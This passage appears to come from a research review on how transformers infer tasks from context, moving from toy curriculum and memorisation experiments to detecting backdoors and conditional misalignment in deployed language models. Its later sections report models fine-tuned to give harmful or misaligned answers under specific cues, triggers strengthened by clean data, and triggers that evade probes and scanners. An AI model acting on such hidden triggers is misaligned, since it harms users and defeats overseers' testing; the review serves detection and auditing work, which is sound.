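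Below the new threshold, the networks updated what they had memorised as the task list changed. With 32 slowly drifting tasks, their predictions stayed close to those of the memorising predictor for the current list through most of training. With faster drift, the predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The networks' implicit priors, which the researchers recovered with predictive Monte Carlo, also followed the slowly drifting list.

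Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues argue that this rules out ordinary Bayesian model selection as an explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all the training data, so the order of the data makes no difference. Over a long run, the drifting tasks cover the whole distribution they came from, so an ordinary Bayesian learner should settle on ridge regression. Instead, some networks followed the current list for hundreds of thousands of steps. The argument applies only to a learner that assumes a fixed list, because a Bayesian learner that expected the list to change could follow it.

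The total number of tasks seen in training does not explain the results either, because many networks saw more tasks than the usual threshold and still memorised the current list. The researchers leave open whether the number of tasks seen recently matters or training favours solutions that stay useful when the data change. They suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would make memorising unstable without adding new tasks. Kinetic competition would also predict a lower threshold, since a network that must keep relearning its list memorises more slowly.

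### Plateaus before selection between families

Plateaus also occur when a network has to learn to choose between task families. Dalal and colleagues report that a network trained on rotations and arbitrary one-to-one rules spent 80,000 steps on a plateau before it suddenly began to select between them. When involutions replaced the rotations, learning was smooth from the start. The researchers attribute the difference to rotations requiring a circuit for modular arithmetic, while involutions require only symbol matching. The 80,000-step figure comes from a single run, so the plateau's length may vary considerably.

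They compare the plateau to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. The comparison is loose, because their code generated new sequences throughout training, so there was no fixed set to memorise. The induction head may be a closer parallel, because the network must both find the shift and apply it to a new symbol, and neither ability improves the prediction much without the other.

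Mixing tasks can help a network get past a plateau or keep it stuck there. In the 2024 curriculum study described earlier, mixed training succeeded on some task families where models trained on a single family failed, but the study does not separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the order of tasks. When two rules conflict, an equal mixture can make learning harder.

### A curriculum that separates two copying rules

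In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four solved examples in each prompt showed which rule applied. One group of networks saw both rules equally often throughout training. The other started with 90% copy-last sequences and moved gradually to an equal mixture. All the networks trained repeatedly on 20,000 fixed sequences, so memorising was possible.

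With the gradual curriculum, all 100 networks learned one rule and then the other, and could apply both to new sequences. Starting with mostly copy-first sequences worked as well as starting with mostly copy-last ones. With the equal mixture, the networks quickly reached 50% accuracy, as if they were choosing between the first and last symbol at random. Only 22 of the 100 reached 90%, and those learned both rules together. In most of the others, the training loss kept falling but accuracy on new sequences didn't improve, which suggests they were memorising the training sequences.

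The two kinds of training also produced different circuits. Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Training | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual curriculum | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Equal mixture, successful networks only | 51.9% | 42.9% |

After the gradual curriculum, copying the last symbol looks like a default that the second attention layer overrides when the examples call for copying the first. Activation patching supports a partial separation between the two rules, with information about copy-last travelling mainly through the second MLP and information about copy-first mainly through the second attention layer. In the networks trained on an equal mixture, both rules depended on attention alone. Networks that perform equally well on the same task can therefore select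 between rules in different ways, depending on the order of their training data. The experiment does not distinguish averaging from hard selection, because any example whose first and last symbols differ reveals the rule.

The separation made one rule easier to change without affecting the other. The researchers fine-tuned the successful networks to output a refusal symbol whenever one of the rules applied, and kept the other rule in 10% of the sequences. Networks from the gradual curriculum rarely refused the wrong task, while those from the equal mixture often did, especially early in fine-tuning. Across many training settings, networks with more specialised circuits, including the few that had developed them from an equal mixture, made fewer of these mistakes.

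A second experiment used short artificial biographies with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". About 40% of the training sentences broke the rules. For one group of networks this rate was constant, and for the other it rose from 5% to 80% during training. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups almost never broke a rule when they generated text freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the networks trained at the constant rate gave more probability to answers that broke it than the other group did.

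## Detecting context-triggered behaviour switches in deployed models

Researchers choose the tasks in a toy experiment, so they know every switch the network might make, but in a deployed language model the important switch may be one nobody planned, such as a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. Several of the toy findings have counterparts in language models, though the evidence for them is weaker.

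### Task inference in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the task-vector geometry of their toy networks in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or its French translation. With more examples, the hidden states moved towards the corner for the correct task. When they applied an unnatural transformation to the input word or the answer, the hidden states stayed almost entirely outside the plane of the familiar tasks, as they do for new tasks in the toy networks. The geometry fitted best in the middle layers of every model except Gemma-3-4B.

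They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of up to 128 statements by one of three personas, followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". The coefficient on the right persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The starting value is weak evidence about the model's prior, because the three coefficients must sum to one and none of them represents the model's usual assistant character. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for these prompts, and the group did not steer the pretrained models. The result is therefore a correlation between hidden states and evidence, and it lacks the causal test that the toy networks passed.

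Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured outputs instead. They asked the same Llama model whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 examples answered in the style of a persona such as a psychopath. They also steered the model by adding a multiple m of a persona vector to its activations. A simple formula fitted the results:

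log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. The formula also gives the tipping point, where the log-odds are zero. If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, an unsteered model reaches this point after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the number to 16.

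For an ideal predictor with independent examples, α would be zero. A positive α means each new example counts for less than the one before, perhaps because the statements repeat much of the same information. More importantly, Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, and averaging can make abrupt switches look gradual.

### Ambiguous prompts and competing tasks

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) studied prompts such as "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, but North Korea could also be the missile's country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge".

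Some attention heads have outputs that, when translated into words, describe the task ("opposite" for antonyms, for example). Ambiguous prompts activated the heads for the intended task less than clear prompts did, and activated the heads for the competing task more. These results are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether a single prompt activates both sets of heads at once.

In another experiment, researchers increased the activation of the "Python" heads while the model was completing JavaScript code. A small increase changed nothing, a moderate one produced Python 90% of the time, and a large one made the model repeat the word "Python". The researchers could set the activation to any value, yet the output switched from one language to the other.

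Ambiguous examples also show how a model combines evidence. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows through Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including putting verbs into the past tense. In the simplest circuit, the model processes each example separately and then pools the results at the end of the prompt. This circuit alone reached 93% accuracy on ordinary past-tense prompts.

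Bakalova and colleagues then made seven of the ten examples ambiguous by using verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same as the present. The full model still reached 95% accuracy, but the simple circuit fell to 56%, and most of its wrong answers copied the verb. The copying and past-tense rules both predict "put" → "put", so an ideal predictor would ignore these examples and rely on the other three, which rule out copying. The simple circuit seems to treat the ambiguous examples as evidence for copying. They raised its accuracy to 90% by restoring connections that let examples influence one another before the pooling step.

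#### Calibration in commercial models

The involution test by Dalal and colleagues is one of the few comparisons of commercial models with an exact posterior. GPT-4o's average entropy error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small network trained for the task (0.011 bits). All five models they tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because only the small network had been trained on this mixture. For the OpenAI models, the researchers had only the five highest output probabilities and spread the remainder evenly over the other symbols. For the other models, they estimated each distribution from 20 samples, which makes it look narrower than it is. Twenty draws from an even distribution over 12 symbols have an average entropy of about 3.1 bits, while the true value is 3.6. Sampling alone could therefore cause an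 error nearly as large as some of those reported.

Asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning did not help. Its written answers were right 9% of the time, close to chance, while its direct next-token predictions were right 21% of the time. On the most informative queries, it gave the correct symbol a probability of 98.7%. A tester who reads only a model's explanation can therefore miss an inference that is clear from its output probabilities.

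### A trigger as evidence

Suppose a model has learned a rare behaviour with prior odds of 1 to 10,000. A certain cue is a million times likelier in text that goes with the rare behaviour than in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the cue are

(1/10,000) × 1,000,000 = 100

or 100 to 1 in favour of the rare behaviour, a probability of 99%. Without the cue, the probability is 0.01%. The model needs no special switch for this, since ordinary Bayesian averaging is enough.

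The change becomes gradual if the tester can divide the cue. Suppose it has six independent parts, and each multiplies the odds by ten:

| Parts present | Odds of the rare behaviour | Averaging | Sharpness of 3 | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 | even | 50% | 50% | tie |
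| 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 100 to 1 | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |

A tester who tried only the first and last rows would see an abrupt switch in every column, so an abrupt change is not evidence of a discrete mechanism. The middle rows distinguish the mechanisms. Under averaging, the log-odds rise by 2.3 with each part.

Text generation can make a graded mechanism look even more like a switch. If the model always outputs its most probable word, a rise from 49% to 51% in the probability of a Python opening switches the whole program to Python. Even with random sampling, a few words of Python make the model more likely to continue in Python. This may explain part of the sharp change that Yang and colleagues observed.

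Some cues can't be divided. If only the complete phrase is associated with the behaviour, its parts provide little evidence, so an averaging model will also change abruptly when the phrase is complete.

### Testing near the tipping point

The results in the table are a reason to vary the strength of a cue instead of only adding or removing it. With no cue, a tester would need about 30,000 sampled answers for a 95% chance of seeing the rare behaviour at least once. Two parts of the cue reduce that number to 300, and three parts reduce it to 32. If the behaviour starts with a recognisable word and the tester can read the model's output probabilities, a single pass can reveal a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% that sampling would almost certainly miss.

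Tests should also combine weak cues. If the odds of a behaviour are 1 to 10,000 without any cue, and two independent cues each multiply those odds by 100, the behaviour appears about 1% of the time with either cue alone and 50% of the time with both. A test of 50 answers with one cue alone would have a 61% chance of never showing the behaviour.

The formula by Bigelow and colleagues suggests a way to find even weaker cues. If steering adds to the log-odds of a behaviour, a tester can steer the model until it shows the suspected behaviour about half the time, and then try different prompts. A cue that triples the odds would then raise the behaviour's rate from 50% to 75%. Without steering, the same cue would raise a rate of 0.01% to only 0.03%.

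This method requires knowing which behaviour to look for and steering only moderately, because the pattern broke down at large strengths. In some models, steering had no clear effect. Steering can also create behaviour that the model would never show by itself, so the tester should run the same prompts on a comparison model and confirm any cue without steering.

Measuring an internal task variable at each cue strength can show where an abrupt change arises. If the variable rises steadily on individual prompts while the output jumps, later layers or the choice of words cause the jump. If the variable jumps too, the model may have made a discrete choice earlier, or the cue may work only as a whole. As in the implied-weight test, the tester should plot each prompt separately. Interventions are still needed to show that the model uses the variable.

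### Backdoors and conditional behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger in the prompt. Conditional behaviours can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

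After training on a mixture of harmless chat and 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22% of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Some models were still misaligned on prompts with coding cues after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

These results fit the idea that context provides evidence about which learned behaviour applies, although Dubiński and colleagues did not test a Bayesian model. On some questions they found abrupt thresholds as the share of insecure code in training increased, but these don't show how a finished model responds to a stronger cue. Clean results on standard questions also can't rule out a low rate of harmful answers. Even if none of 100 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

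The cues may not mean what a tester expects. Some developers add an instruction permitting the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model will not show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that similarly worded instructions could trigger misalignment after training, even when they meant the opposite.

#### When clean data strengthens a trigger

Testing the suspicious part of a dataset by itself can be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists came from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German, and every prompt mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the original model to the training data, without the name or the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered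 in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned one of the other names they tried.

Their explanation uses ridge regression. In the first dataset, the name and the number task always occur together, so the data can't show which one predicts German, and the penalty on large weights favours the task. The clean lists contain the task without German, so the name becomes the better predictor. In the trigger calculation, the clean data increase the name's likelihood ratio. An audit should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture.

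The same study includes a rare test of an approximate cue. After training on a mixture with some examples of cheating on tasks, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the system prompt used with those examples, compared with 4.3% before training. A similar prompt that didn't mention cheating raised the rate from 5.0% to between 9.5% and 10.7%, or 40% to 50% of the full effect. This suggests that the behaviour gets stronger as the prompt gets closer to the one used in training, but one approximate prompt is not enough to show how quickly. Clarke and colleagues used small models and, for this experiment, reported each training run at its worst point.

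Other studies disagree about whether inputs that only resemble the trigger can activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored models that also gave harmful answers to words other than the original trigger.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor's trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detection method picked out related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. A tester who tried those phrases and looked only at the outputs would not have discovered it.

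### Probes and trigger scanners

Probes can sometimes detect a backdoor without being trained on its trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), linear probes on deliberately backdoored models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it in more than 99% of random pairs. Some of these probes were trained only on generic contrasting prompts without the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes their success to the large difference between the activations on the two kinds of prompt, and cautions that such probes do not support causal claims.

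Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the probe flags 99% of those prompts and 1% of the rest. Then only about 1 in 100 flagged prompts contains a trigger. The probe's accuracy may also be lower on other model families, or on behaviours that nobody planted.

Two studies of harmless backdoors that switch the output language show why detection and causation need separate tests. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing the attention and MLP features rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it.

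*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French when given a Latin phrase. Probes for the output language still indicate English through the middle and later layers, although the signal that causes the switch is already present. A probe for the expected behaviour can therefore miss a trigger that the model has already encoded.

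Scanners try to reconstruct the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* searches for memorised training examples and recurring phrases. On a task involving insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. It is designed mainly for fixed phrases. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers based on changing or more abstract features remain hard to detect.

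### Obstacles to applying the toy results

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks and behaviours that a language model has learned. A method that divides the model's hidden state among three known personas will still give three coefficients even if a fourth is active. Checking how much of the hidden state the three explain can reveal a poor fit, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

Without an exact posterior, a tester can't measure sharpness from outputs in the usual way. A cue that multiplies the odds by 100 has the same effect on a model with sharpness 1 as a cue that multiplies them by 10 has on a model with sharpness 2. The constants that Bigelow and colleagues fitted combine the strength of the evidence with the model's response to it. Their formula can therefore predict a tipping point without showing whether the model is calibrated.

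Post-training weakens the theoretical reason to expect averaging. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, but reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers. If one answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct and another 0.3, sampling them in those proportions is right 58% of the time and always choosing the first is right 70%, so this kind of reward favours hard selection. Sharpness measured before post-training may therefore not apply to the deployed model.

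The number of possible cues is the hardest obstacle. Forty candidate cues form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, without counting changes in wording or order. A model that passes tests of all these combinations may still respond to a cue outside the forty.
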